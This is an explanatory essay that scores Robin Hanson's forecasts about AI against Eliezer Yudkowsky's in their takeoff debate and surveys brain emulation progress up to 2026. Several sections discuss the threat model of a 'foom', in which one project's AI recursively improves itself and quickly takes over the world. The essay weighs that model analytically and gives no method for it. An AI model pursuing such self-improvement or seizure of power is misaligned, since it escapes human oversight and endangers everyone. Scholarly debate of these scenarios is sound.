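# How the slow-takeoff economists' AI predictions have fared in the 2020s

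## The economists, their predictions and how to score them

From the 1990s on, a few economists tried to forecast how machine intelligence would change the world, using growth theory, the history of innovation and the study of how firms compete. The best known is Robin Hanson of George Mason University in Virginia, who held that machines able to do human work would change the economy even more than farming and industry had. But he expected them to arrive late, after many small improvements by many firms, and he thought the first of them would probably be copies of human brains.

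AI developers have since made rapid progress without copying any brain, so much of what Hanson predicted can now be checked. This takes care because he made the predictions over a quarter of a century, they concern different things, and some apply only after someone builds human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can do.

### From AI research to economics

Hanson worked in AI before economics. He recalled in *This Time Isn't Different* that around 1983 he read an article by Ted Nelson on hypertext and another by Doug Lenat on artificial intelligence, gave up a physics doctorate at the University of Chicago and moved to Silicon Valley. He wrote in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) that he was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at the aerospace company Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre.

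The 1980s AI boom drew Hanson in and then disappointed him. In about 1986 he wrote a parable about a kingdom where a prospector finds a gold nugget in the hills. The king pays well-credentialed gold experts to look for more, they buy bulldozers and dig wherever digging is convenient, and after years without gold the king cuts off the money. Hanson added in a postscript that the hills really did hold gold, as he still thought AI research would soon produce valuable results. He later gave up that hope and came to see the 1980s boom as one of a series of automation booms that had come every few decades for centuries, each with loud warnings that machines were about to put everyone out of work. He based much of his later forecasting on that view of history.

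He then retrained as a social scientist, earning a doctorate at Caltech in 1997 and joining George Mason University's economics faculty in 1999, according to the university's page *Robin D Hanson*. His book *The Age of Em*, about a society of copied brains, came out in June 2016.

### Copied brains and programmed minds

A brain emulation, or "em", would be a computer model built from a scan of a particular human brain, and it would behave as that person would. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described what might follow if ems, which he then called "uploads", arrived before other forms of human-level AI. In Voices in AI's *Episode 60*, a podcast interview from about 2018, he named the technologies needed to make one: cheap, fast parallel computers; scans that capture a brain in enough spatial and chemical detail; and a model of how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals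 into outgoing ones. Nobody would need to know how the brain as a whole produces thought. Hanson compared the work to porting a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do by understanding the language it is written in, without understanding the program itself.

The alternative is de novo AI, which developers program or train without copying a particular brain. The large language models behind today's chatbots are an example. Hanson expected emulations to come first because designing a mind from scratch might be among the hardest design tasks people will ever face. If so, computers would match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence, and people who understood only the brain's small parts could copy one before others managed to design a mind.

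### The debates with Yudkowsky

Hanson stated his views most fully in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who at the time wanted to build a self-improving AI. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the whole exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

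Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, with the change in economic growth that follows. Yudkowsky expected a local explosion, or "foom", in which one project's AI repeatedly improves itself, using each gain to make the next, and leaves the rest of the world behind. He imagined this taking weeks or hours and producing an AI that could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. Hanson expected a slow takeoff, spread over years and many firms, with no single project far ahead. Even in this slow takeoff, he thought the economy would grow at an extraordinary rate once machines could replace workers, but he doubted that one team would produce that growth alone.

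Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its engineers own a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to themselves, and plan to emerge only when they can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools for making better computer tools and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart saw where computing was going long before most people did, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones, and he saw no reason why a small team of AI minds should be an exception.

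Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He argued that what counts is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also used the origin of life to argue that an observer who had watched nine billion years of lifeless stars could not have predicted a squirrel by extrapolating from them, and would have needed to reason about replication instead.

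In his answer, Hanson preferred concepts that economists had already applied to many different events. He therefore treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the relevant precedents for machine minds. Farming and industry each brought a new growth mode, a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Forecasting from similar past cases, rather than from the details of the present one, is called the outside view.

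They also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful, which took up much of the 2011 debate. Hanson emphasized content, his word for accumulated knowledge, skills and methods, while Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, the basic design of the system that uses them. If content matters most, a newcomer with a brilliant design must still gather or buy what everyone else has built up, whereas a few insights in one laboratory might be enough if architecture matters more.

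Hanson and Yudkowsky still agreed on much. In November 2008 Hanson listed what both accepted, including that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk and would more likely than not appear within a century. They differed only modestly over whether emulation or hand-coded AI would succeed first. They disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

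### A small tradition

Most of this work is Hanson's, but William Nordhaus of Yale reached a related conclusion separately. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Nordhaus asked whether computing might soon push economic growth above 20% a year, and estimated from tests on American data that this was a century or more away. He drew on older work by Herbert Simon and William Baumol, and cited Hanson's growth paper. His analysis depends heavily on whether information can substitute for the economy's other inputs. Where it cannot, the economy has weak links, which are tasks that AI cannot yet do and that limit the output of everything depending on them. Nordhaus also noted that macroeconomists had written little about the subject.

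Economists who did read Hanson were skeptical. A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and from many places, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. A reviewer of Hanson's *The Age of Em* at Econlib (2016) granted brain emulation for the sake of argument but still judged the reasoning not very rigorous.

The wider profession does not share Hanson's view of growth after advanced AI either. In the 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which, by 2030, robots can do every task in an autonomous factory. Their median forecast for American growth in that scenario was about 3.5% a year. At that rate the economy would double in roughly twenty years, whereas Hanson has said that an economy of emulations might double every month.

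### What Hanson predicted

Hanson kept making forecasts after the 2008 debate. In 2012 he asked a few AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and used their answers to estimate how far they had left to go. In December 2016, in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, he wrote about deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that set off the boom of the 2010s. In September 2019 he discussed most of these topics again in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Seven of his predictions are specific enough to score.

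| Prediction | Date and source | In one line | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation first | 1994 as a scenario, Hanson; 2008 as a forecast, Hanson and Yudkowsky | Copied brains will probably reach human level before de novo AI does | Structural |
| A century or more to human-level AI | 2012, Hanson; 2019, AI Impacts | At the pace of recent decades, at least a century of work remains | Timing |
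| Many specialised tools and much stored knowledge | 2008 and 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky; 2019, AI Impacts | Intelligence comes from many partly general tools and a large body of content, more than from one clever design | Structural |
| Gradual progress | 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky; 2019, AI Impacts | Most progress comes in small steps, with an occasional larger one | Structural |
| Progress shared among developers | 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky | Leaks, common standards and trade keep any one project from leaving the rest behind | Structural |
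| Limited economic effect from deep learning | 2016, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* | The method pays mainly on a few very large problems and will not remake the world economy in two decades | Both |
| An early end to the boom | 2016, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*; about 2018, Voices in AI | So far as the boom rests on grand hopes it "must soon bust", and a slump in AI is the likeliest sequel | Timing |

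Hanson's prediction of a century or more is compatible with his accepting in 2008 that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, because he expected emulation to arrive sooner than AI built as ordinary software. In 2008 he guessed that emulation would take two to six decades. In the interview of about 2018 he gave it roughly a century or less, but said ordinary software would need centuries at its past rate of progress. His longest timelines are therefore for de novo AI, the kind developers have been building.

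### Timing claims and structural claims

A timing claim is a prediction of when something will happen, and a structural claim is a prediction of how it will happen, whatever the date. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, after thousands of small improvements at dozens of firms, Hanson's estimate of a century would be badly wrong, but his account of gradual, shared progress would still hold. If instead one laboratory's program took over the world in a week in 2150, he would be right about the date but wrong in nearly all his structural claims.

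A forecaster who missed only the date can revise it and keep the theory, but one who was wrong about the mechanism needs another theory. The two kinds of error can overlap. Hanson reached his estimate of a century by assuming that AI would keep advancing at about its past speed, so a much earlier arrival would also count against that assumption. His claim that emulation would come first is structural, since it concerns the route, but he derived it by comparing two dates. The claim about deep learning and the economy combines a view of how the technology spreads with a two-decade period ending in 2036.

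### Scoring by surprise

Several people have since judged the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* uses a rule that works well for all seven predictions. The rule compares Hanson's view with the rival view and credits the one whose believers would have been less surprised by what happened.

Suppose, for example, that one view gave an outcome a probability of 60% and the other gave it 20%. If the outcome occurs, the evidence favours the first view by 3 to 1 (60 to 20), and a reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of 75%. If it doesn't occur, the evidence favours the second view by 2 to 1 (80 to 40).

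Hanson used the same idea when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical series of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, so it would be only "one or two bits of surprise". Each bit represents one halving of probability, so an event with probability *p* carries a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits. In the invented example, the first believer is surprised by 0.74 bits and the second by 2.32. The difference of 1.58 bits is equivalent to the 3-to-1 ratio, because 2 to the power 1.58 is about 3.

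When both sides made the same prediction, the ratio is 1 to 1 and neither earns any credit. Hanson and Yudkowsky both said that machine intelligence would matter enormously, so the importance of AI in the 2020s does not favour either of them. Scores also depend on confidence. Because Hanson only leaned towards emulation, he loses less if it comes second than someone who had been sure it would come first.

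The rule also shows that some striking facts are weak evidence. Hanson's figures for the chance of a suddenly all-powerful AI, rounded, were 1% for himself and 10% for Yudkowsky. On those figures, if no such AI ever appears, the evidence favours Hanson by 99 to 90, barely more than even, and if one does appear, it favours Yudkowsky by 10 to 1. If Yudkowsky's real figure had been 50%, a permanent absence would favour Hanson by about 2 to 1. An absence up to 2026 is weaker evidence than a permanent one, because the estimates had no deadline.

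Yudkowsky is the rival on only some points. He declined to name a date for machine intelligence, telling readers "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". On the century claim, the natural opponents are the AI researchers who, as Hanson acknowledged in 2019, tended to answer 40 or 50 years. On the economy, the opponents are those who expected automation to sweep through the labour market, such as Frey and Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that about 47% of American jobs were at risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

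This scoring still has two weaknesses. The debaters put numbers on few of their predictions, so most of the ratios have to come from judgement. The predictions also overlap. Gradual progress and shared progress both follow from Hanson's belief that innovation consists mostly of small insights from many people, so multiplying their ratios would count some of the same evidence twice.

Much of Hanson's work can't yet be tested this way, because it describes the world after human-level AI. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he forecast a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In *The Age of Em*, emulations typically run about a thousand times faster than people, and most of them are copies of the few hundred most productive humans. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled how machines first raise wages by making workers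 more productive, and may later lower them by taking over the jobs. In Nordhaus's model of runaway growth, wages instead climb ever faster while the workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

These claims are about how the economy would behave once AI can do nearly all the work people do, and as of December 2026 no AI system can. Ordinary growth figures are therefore not evidence against the prediction that the economy would double every month, nor are impressive AI models yet evidence for it.

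## Three verdicts on how the predictions turned out

People who have revisited the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate disagree about who came out ahead. Some think Hanson did a little better than Yudkowsky. Others think Hanson was wrong about what mattered most, which was how soon capable AI would come and how general it would be. Others divide the credit, and some of them add that the main event the two men argued about has not happened yet.

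Most of this scoring has taken place on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, where many readers share his fears about AI. The most detailed review there still favoured Hanson.

### The case that Hanson did better

That review is the 2023 post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. To avoid cherry-picking quotations from two long careers, it uses a single document, the roughly 700-page book of the debate, which covers 2008 to 2013. It scores only questions that had strong evidence by 2023, and mostly those on which the debaters had stated their positions more than once. The reviewer skimmed some passages that seemed irrelevant, such as those on the origin of life, and warned that the most likely serious mistake was overlooking an important statement.

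The reviewer phrased each item as a claim that Yudkowsky would affirm and Hanson would deny, and scored it by how surprising it was. Five of the seven items seemed fairly easy to judge, while the verdicts on the other two depended on how one read the debate.

| Claim (Yudkowsky for, Hanson against) | Reviewer's call | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | The best modern systems have no need of it |
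| De novo AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI is well on its way and emulation is not, but both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers settled on similar designs and now reuse parts of one system in another |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson | A better basic design helps with speech, text and images alike |
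| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress after 2012 relied on huge increases in computing power |
| Human knowledge matters little next to the right architecture | None | A Go program did without it, but language models depend on it |
| Simple architectures will generalise widely | None | Yudkowsky may not have predicted this in the debate |

Hanson therefore won three of the five clear items. The reviewer concluded that he "probably does a little better", and thought a reasonable reader could judge the result anything from a draw to a large win for Hanson. Weighting the Cyc item heavily might produce a draw, but the reviewer thought this would be odd, because computing power was perhaps the central trend in AI over the previous dozen years.

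Hanson's best predictions also went against appearances at the time. In 2008 Yudkowsky found the designs researchers were presenting at AI conferences so different that he could hardly imagine any two exchanging knowledge, and he expected this to continue. Hanson expected the variety to shrink. He argued that new technologies usually start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a standard one as people learn what works. AI developers did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on one type, the transformer.

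This left the reviewer "mildly surprised by how well some economic abstractions hold up" compared with Yudkowsky's newer and less tested ideas. Hanson preferred tested concepts because people who invent a theory to explain the past can't easily tell whether they have explained it or only fitted a story to it. Yudkowsky reasoned, for example, that algorithms account for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, even though human brains are four times as large, and he expected them to matter most in AI too.

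### The case that he missed what mattered most

Yudkowsky thinks that events favoured him. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. As he recalled the debate, Hanson had expected AI to need training in many separate domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky had replied that people can design cars even though no part of the brain is specialised for it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, then handled a wider range of tasks with a simpler architecture than even he had expected.

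Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better without using any of it. He took this as evidence against Hanson's view that accumulated human knowledge would stand in the way of rapid gains.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he had a strong record. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended him in the comments. He remembered Yudkowsky as the one who had said that AI was important and would come sooner than people thought, when the typical estimate in their community was 50 to 100 years. Kokotajlo wrote that human-level AI now looked likely to arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, and that brain emulation looked unlikely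 to arrive first. He added that AI did not seem to be turning into a collection of specialised modules from many subcontractors, like an F-35 fighter jet. Most important to him, AI had become something that people should already be preparing for.

Zack M. Davis, another commenter, found two awkward statements by Hanson. Hanson had expected AIs to use Cyc's database "well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings", and language models have proved this wrong. He had also called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. That could still prove true, since nobody has created human-level intelligence yet, but much of language models' ability comes from the kind of process Hanson dismissed.

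This case is strongest for someone who had to act on the forecasts. A person who believed Hanson in 2008 would have had little reason to spend the next decade preparing for de novo AI, and might have watched brain scanning for early warnings instead. Knowing that AI firms would converge on common designs would not have made up for that. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought that Yudkowsky had wrongly dismissed large, crude neural networks, but that most of his argument could survive the correction. The commenter did not know how to defend Hanson's position at all.

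### The case for dividing the credit

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued with Yudkowsky about how gradual AI progress will be, gave a mixed verdict in the comments under Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had done unusually well and Hanson unusually badly on how optimistic to be about AI, and he called Hanson's long timelines "particularly crazy". He also thought events had favoured Yudkowsky's preference for general methods over engineering for each domain.

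But the debate had been about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and on that question Christiano thought the evidence favored Hanson. AI projects now cost billions of dollars and required enormous computing contracts. People were discussing whether a company worth $10 trillion might grow explosively to $300 trillion, by which he meant roughly the size of the whole world economy. He considered this different from nine people taking over with a program of their own.

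Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected that small software teams often beat large ones, and that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3. Christiano replied that neither model had come close to taking over the world. He said that even if AI coding tools made a small team three times as productive, their makers were selling them to everybody, which was much closer to Hanson's story than to Yudkowsky's. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names in the credits for GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected many small groups to stay less than a year behind the leaders.

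A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* divided the credit in almost the same way. The commenter gave Yudkowsky an "obvious advantage" on short timelines and very general architectures, and gave Hanson the advantage on the importance of computing power, massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. In the commenter's view, one man had been clearly wrong and the other basically right on each group of questions.

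The same commenter disagreed with the reviewer on individual items. The commenter gave the item on exchanging knowledge to Yudkowsky because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. The reviewer had declined to pick a winner on the value of human knowledge, but the commenter chose Hanson because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts.

Christiano divided the credit between Hanson and Yudkowsky but still judged Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 to be the better one. Kokotajlo accepted several of Christiano's points in Hanson's favour and concluded that the result depended on how much weight each question deserved.

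### Is it too early to judge?

The commenter who divided the credit also thought it reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the questions. Hanson believed the decisive period was still fairly far away. Yudkowsky believed it was close, but expected much to change by the time an intelligence explosion began. Fifteen or twenty years of evidence cannot settle a forecast like Hanson's. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the revolution he had in mind as one in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention opening the way to others, as gears led to steam engines and then to railways.

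Hanson still treats a future local explosion as an open question. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are "each quite rare". A local explosion would seem to need all three. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand.

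A reader replied that large jumps and broad improvements probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would make fast progress. If one guaranteed the other, the chance in this invented example would rise to one in a hundred. Hanson's argument therefore depends on each condition being rare and on the two not sharing a cause. Yudkowsky proposed self-improvement as a cause of both.

If the local explosion is what counts, most of the items people have scored so far are side questions, though they can still be useful evidence. Learning that knowledge spreads easily between projects should make a local explosion seem less likely, because it gives a reason to doubt that one project would run far ahead. It can't rule one out, because a future system might work differently from today's.

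### How well the scoring holds up

The 2023 reviewer used only one book, which made cherry-picking harder but excluded some of the Hanson forecasts most likely to be proved wrong. The review covers emulation, specialised tools and knowledge, gradual progress and sharing. It omits the century estimate, the economic effect of deep learning and the early end of the boom, all of which Hanson forecast outside the debate. A reader could therefore accept every judgement in the review and still conclude that Hanson was badly wrong about dates.

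Yudkowsky's supporters have a similar problem, because he refused to name a decade in the debate. Kokotajlo therefore credited him with a general attitude rather than a forecast that anyone could have checked. Kokotajlo's point that AI turned out to be a very big deal doesn't favor Yudkowsky over Hanson, who had also said it would be.

Weighing one disputed item differently can reverse the result. Suppose that each clear item favours its winner by 3 to 1, except for emulation, which favours Yudkowsky by only 1.5 to 1. These ratios are invented, but no one has better ones. Hanson's three wins multiply to 27 and Yudkowsky's two to 4.5, so Hanson leads by 6 to 1. But the reviewer admitted that the two items on sharing mirror each other, and counting them once cuts Hanson's lead to 2 to 1. One commenter thought the part about exchanging knowledge should go to Yudkowsky. If the whole combined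 item goes to him, he leads by 4.5 to 1.

The lesson about tested economic concepts also depends on very few cases. Both of Hanson's wins on sharing came from one idea, that technologies converge on standard forms. His view of computing power owed less to economics. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as repeating "the usual lore among older artificial intelligence researchers", who thought that most new designs rearranged old ones and that success came when hardware was cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. Hanson's long timelines also came from extrapolating the past. The economic approach has one success here, which is encouraging but can't show that it generally works better.

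Much of the remaining disagreement comes from vague wording. Yudkowsky thought a handful of insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and put the number at about ten in one place and at one or two in another. Hanson expected many small insights and a few large ones. The reviewer favoured Hanson if the question is how developers make progress, but Yudkowsky if it is whether the finished system has a simple design. In Hanson's favour, the reviewer cited OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as the product of a hundred small improvements. The debaters also had trouble identifying exactly where they disagreed at the time. Late in their exchange, Yudkowsky wrote a post called "True Sources of Disagreement", and Hanson followed with "What Core Argument?".

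Relying on memory makes this problem worse. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but could not find the argument about car design that Yudkowsky remembered making. The closest passage was a prediction that an AI able to replace a human at a job like biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. That prediction is about broad ability and leaves open whether the AI's design would be simple.

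The reviewer wrote that Hanson put the chance of "doom" from AI below 1% and Yudkowsky above 99%, but these figures can mislead. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recalled Hanson estimating a chance of about 30% that humans would go extinct within a year of human-level AI. Others pointed out that Hanson is content with some futures in which machines replace humanity, and Yudkowsky would certainly call those futures doom.

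Hanson's position is also hard to test because it has so many parts. When Yudkowsky raised AlphaGo Zero, Hanson answered that it was very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools might improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge. This is a fair reply, as Go is a narrow task, but it means that hardly any result from a game-playing program could have proved him wrong. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, the host of a 2024 debate with Hanson says he prepared by practising Hanson's side until he could imitate it, but still failed to anticipate some of Hanson's answers. He describes the position as a lattice of claims that support one another.

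Davis, who had supplied some of the best evidence against Hanson, doubted that anyone could turn such comparisons into a track record. He thought it was almost as easy to explain afterwards why your view was "less surprised" as to rationalise the view in the first place. Jotto999 wanted forecasters to state probabilities in advance on questions with clear answers. Yudkowsky had instead mocked the users of Metaculus, a site that scores such forecasts, for moving their expected date for AI about five years closer because of evidence that had not changed his own view. He later claimed credit for implying that the date would move closer again.

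Another commenter, artifex, was unimpressed, and gave an 80% chance that the date would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years, simply because it moved around so much. The site's forecast went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038, so a prediction of a five-year move in either direction would have been right.

After a lot of effort, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one proper bet to agree on. Christiano gave about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky about 16%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by 2 to 1, or one bit, and scoring it doesn't require interpreting what either of them meant. This is weak evidence, though, and Christiano had warned that the outcome would be mostly noise. Hanson and Yudkowsky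 made no predictions that can be scored as easily.

Finally, the reviewer was writing in 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared. They left Yudkowsky's prediction about broadly capable AI unscored, partly because no AI could yet plan over long periods. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is more evidence for judging that prediction. The reviewer also gave Hanson a fraction of a point on human knowledge only if language models mattered more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero did. That was uncertain then and looks much more likely now. But the same progress makes Hanson's long timelines, which the reviewer did not score, look worse.

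### Where the verdicts part

The people who have judged the debate disagree, or have left gaps, on five questions:

1. On the route to human-level AI, they mostly agree that emulation has fallen behind. They differ over how much this should cost Hanson, who only leaned towards it.
2. On the date, Hanson's critics treat his long timelines as his worst mistake, while the review that favours him does not score them.
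3. On design, both sides can claim language models, which have a fairly simple architecture but learn from an enormous amount of human writing.
4. On pace and spread, they disagree about whether a hundred small improvements or a few simple ideas better describe recent progress, and about whether reusing published methods counts as sharing between AIs.
5. On economic effect, they have looked at how much money AI projects need and whether they sell their products, but hardly at all at what those products have done to output, wages or jobs.

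## Did brain emulation come before other AI?

By December 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Researchers had a complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, and a computer model built on that map reproduces parts of how a fly feeds and grooms itself. De novo AI holds conversations and writes software. Hanson's prediction that copied brains would reach human level first could now come true only if de novo AI stalled just short of that level for decades. His estimate of how long emulation would take still looks reasonable, and his larger mistake was overestimating how long de novo AI would take.

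### Why copying looked easier

In 1994 Hanson argued that once computers matched the brain's power, people who copied a brain could use software that already worked, while programmers who wanted to design a mind from scratch would first have to find out how intelligence works. Nobody knew how many discoveries that would take.

Hanson could list what copying a brain required: scanning, models of each kind of brain cell, and computing power. With good enough cell models, the complete model should behave like the original person even if it got many details wrong. Hanson argued that such cell models must exist, because physics is local and brains keep working after small disturbances, but he conceded that they might be hard to find.

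Forecasters can measure progress in all three technologies, so they can extend the trends and estimate a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists this as an advantage of emulation, because scanning resolution and simulation speed are clearer milestones than tests of AI ability. De novo AI had no equivalent list of technologies to track, and in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said people did not have a good sense of how much research it still needed.

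In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he used to estimate when computers would match the brain and treat that as a date for AI. He stopped when he realised that a mind designed differently from the brain might need a very different amount of computing power. This objection applies much less to forecasts of emulation, which keeps the brain's design. Hanson could therefore estimate a rough date for emulation, but neither man could calculate one for other AI.

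### How sure Hanson was

The 1994 essay mostly explored what would happen if uploads came first, though Hanson added that "as scenarios go, this one seems rather likely". In November 2008 he accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that direct programming was many decades from success, and guessed that emulation would come first, in two to six decades.

Hanson later gave longer dates for both routes. In his talk *The Age of Em*, which shares its title with his book, he said that ordinary software would need two to four centuries at its past pace to reach human-level ability. But in the Voices in AI interview he allowed that other AI might come first, saying that conventional software or machine learning "could be how we eventually make robots as smart as people".

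### What researchers have mapped

In the fullest recent survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Much of the progress since 2008 has been in connectomes, which are maps of a brain's neurons and the synapses through which they signal to each other.

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct the software's mistakes. This proofreading takes the most labour. The table combines the survey's figures with costs from *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the survey's project leader.

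| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Mapped so far | Cost or labour per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | The whole nervous system, several times | About $16,500 for the first map, in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | The whole brain, with over 50 million synapses | About $100 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex: 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, mostly not proofread | About $1,000 for proofreading alone |
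| Human | 86 billion | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ | 1 mm³ of cortex: 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, with 104 cells proofread in the first release | Over 3.5 hours of expert proofreading |

Mapping a fly's brain costs about $14 million at $100 per neuron. The best-known fly map took 33 person-years of proofreading. The mouse sample is only about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and by January 2025 people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

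### What the simulations can and cannot do

A group led by Philip Shiu published the leading model of a whole fly brain in 2024. It has more than 127,000 neurons, connected as they are in the map. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would cause a neuron that extends its feeding organ to fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

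They then compared the model with experiments on real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, it got 91% of 164 predictions right. It correctly predicted, for example, which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. This supports an important part of Hanson's argument, because an accurate wiring map and a crude model of the cells were enough to reproduce some behaviour without anyone programming in a theory of how flies feed.

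But this is a small part of what a fly does. The simulated neurons are silent until the researchers stimulate them, and the model leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how circuits behave. Schons notes that the virtual fly doesn't fly, socialise, learn or sing. Other virtual flies do walk and fly realistically, but the best of them use artificial neural networks that researchers trained to imitate real flies, which is de novo AI rather than brain emulation.

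The roundworm suggests that a wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had the worm's map since 1986, yet no simulation reproduces everything it does, though the best models crawl in a realistic zigzag and respond to simple sensations. When researchers stimulated individual neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often did not travel as the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. Recording a living worm's neurons is also difficult, and the best recordings capture about half of them, or fewer when the worm can move freely.

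Researchers have modelled only parts of the mouse brain. One simulation of the visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. But the team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The project showed that computers can run a network of that size, but it didn't copy anyone's mind.

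Most of these models also keep the strengths of their synapses fixed, so they can't learn. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, explains why this is hard to fix. Learning over hours and days depends on proteins and gene activity, and scientists would have to watch individual synapses change in an intact brain to find the rules that govern it. The imaging methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue, so scientists can look only once. The memo predicts that an emulation with fixed synapses would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Such an emulation would be of little use to an employer because it couldn't remember instructions given earlier in the day.

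### From a fly to a human

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse, so a human has about 600,000 times as many as a fly. A human brain also has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's, and volume largely determines how long microscopes take to scan a brain.

At the fly's price of $100 per neuron, a map of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that a mouse map would cost about a billion dollars at $10 per neuron, and a human map would cost that much at one cent per neuron. The price has fallen about 165-fold since the 1986 worm map. Going from $100 to one cent would require another 10,000-fold fall, which would take about 70 years at the average pace of the past four decades. Even that estimate is optimistic, since human neurons are much larger than a fly's and harder to trace.

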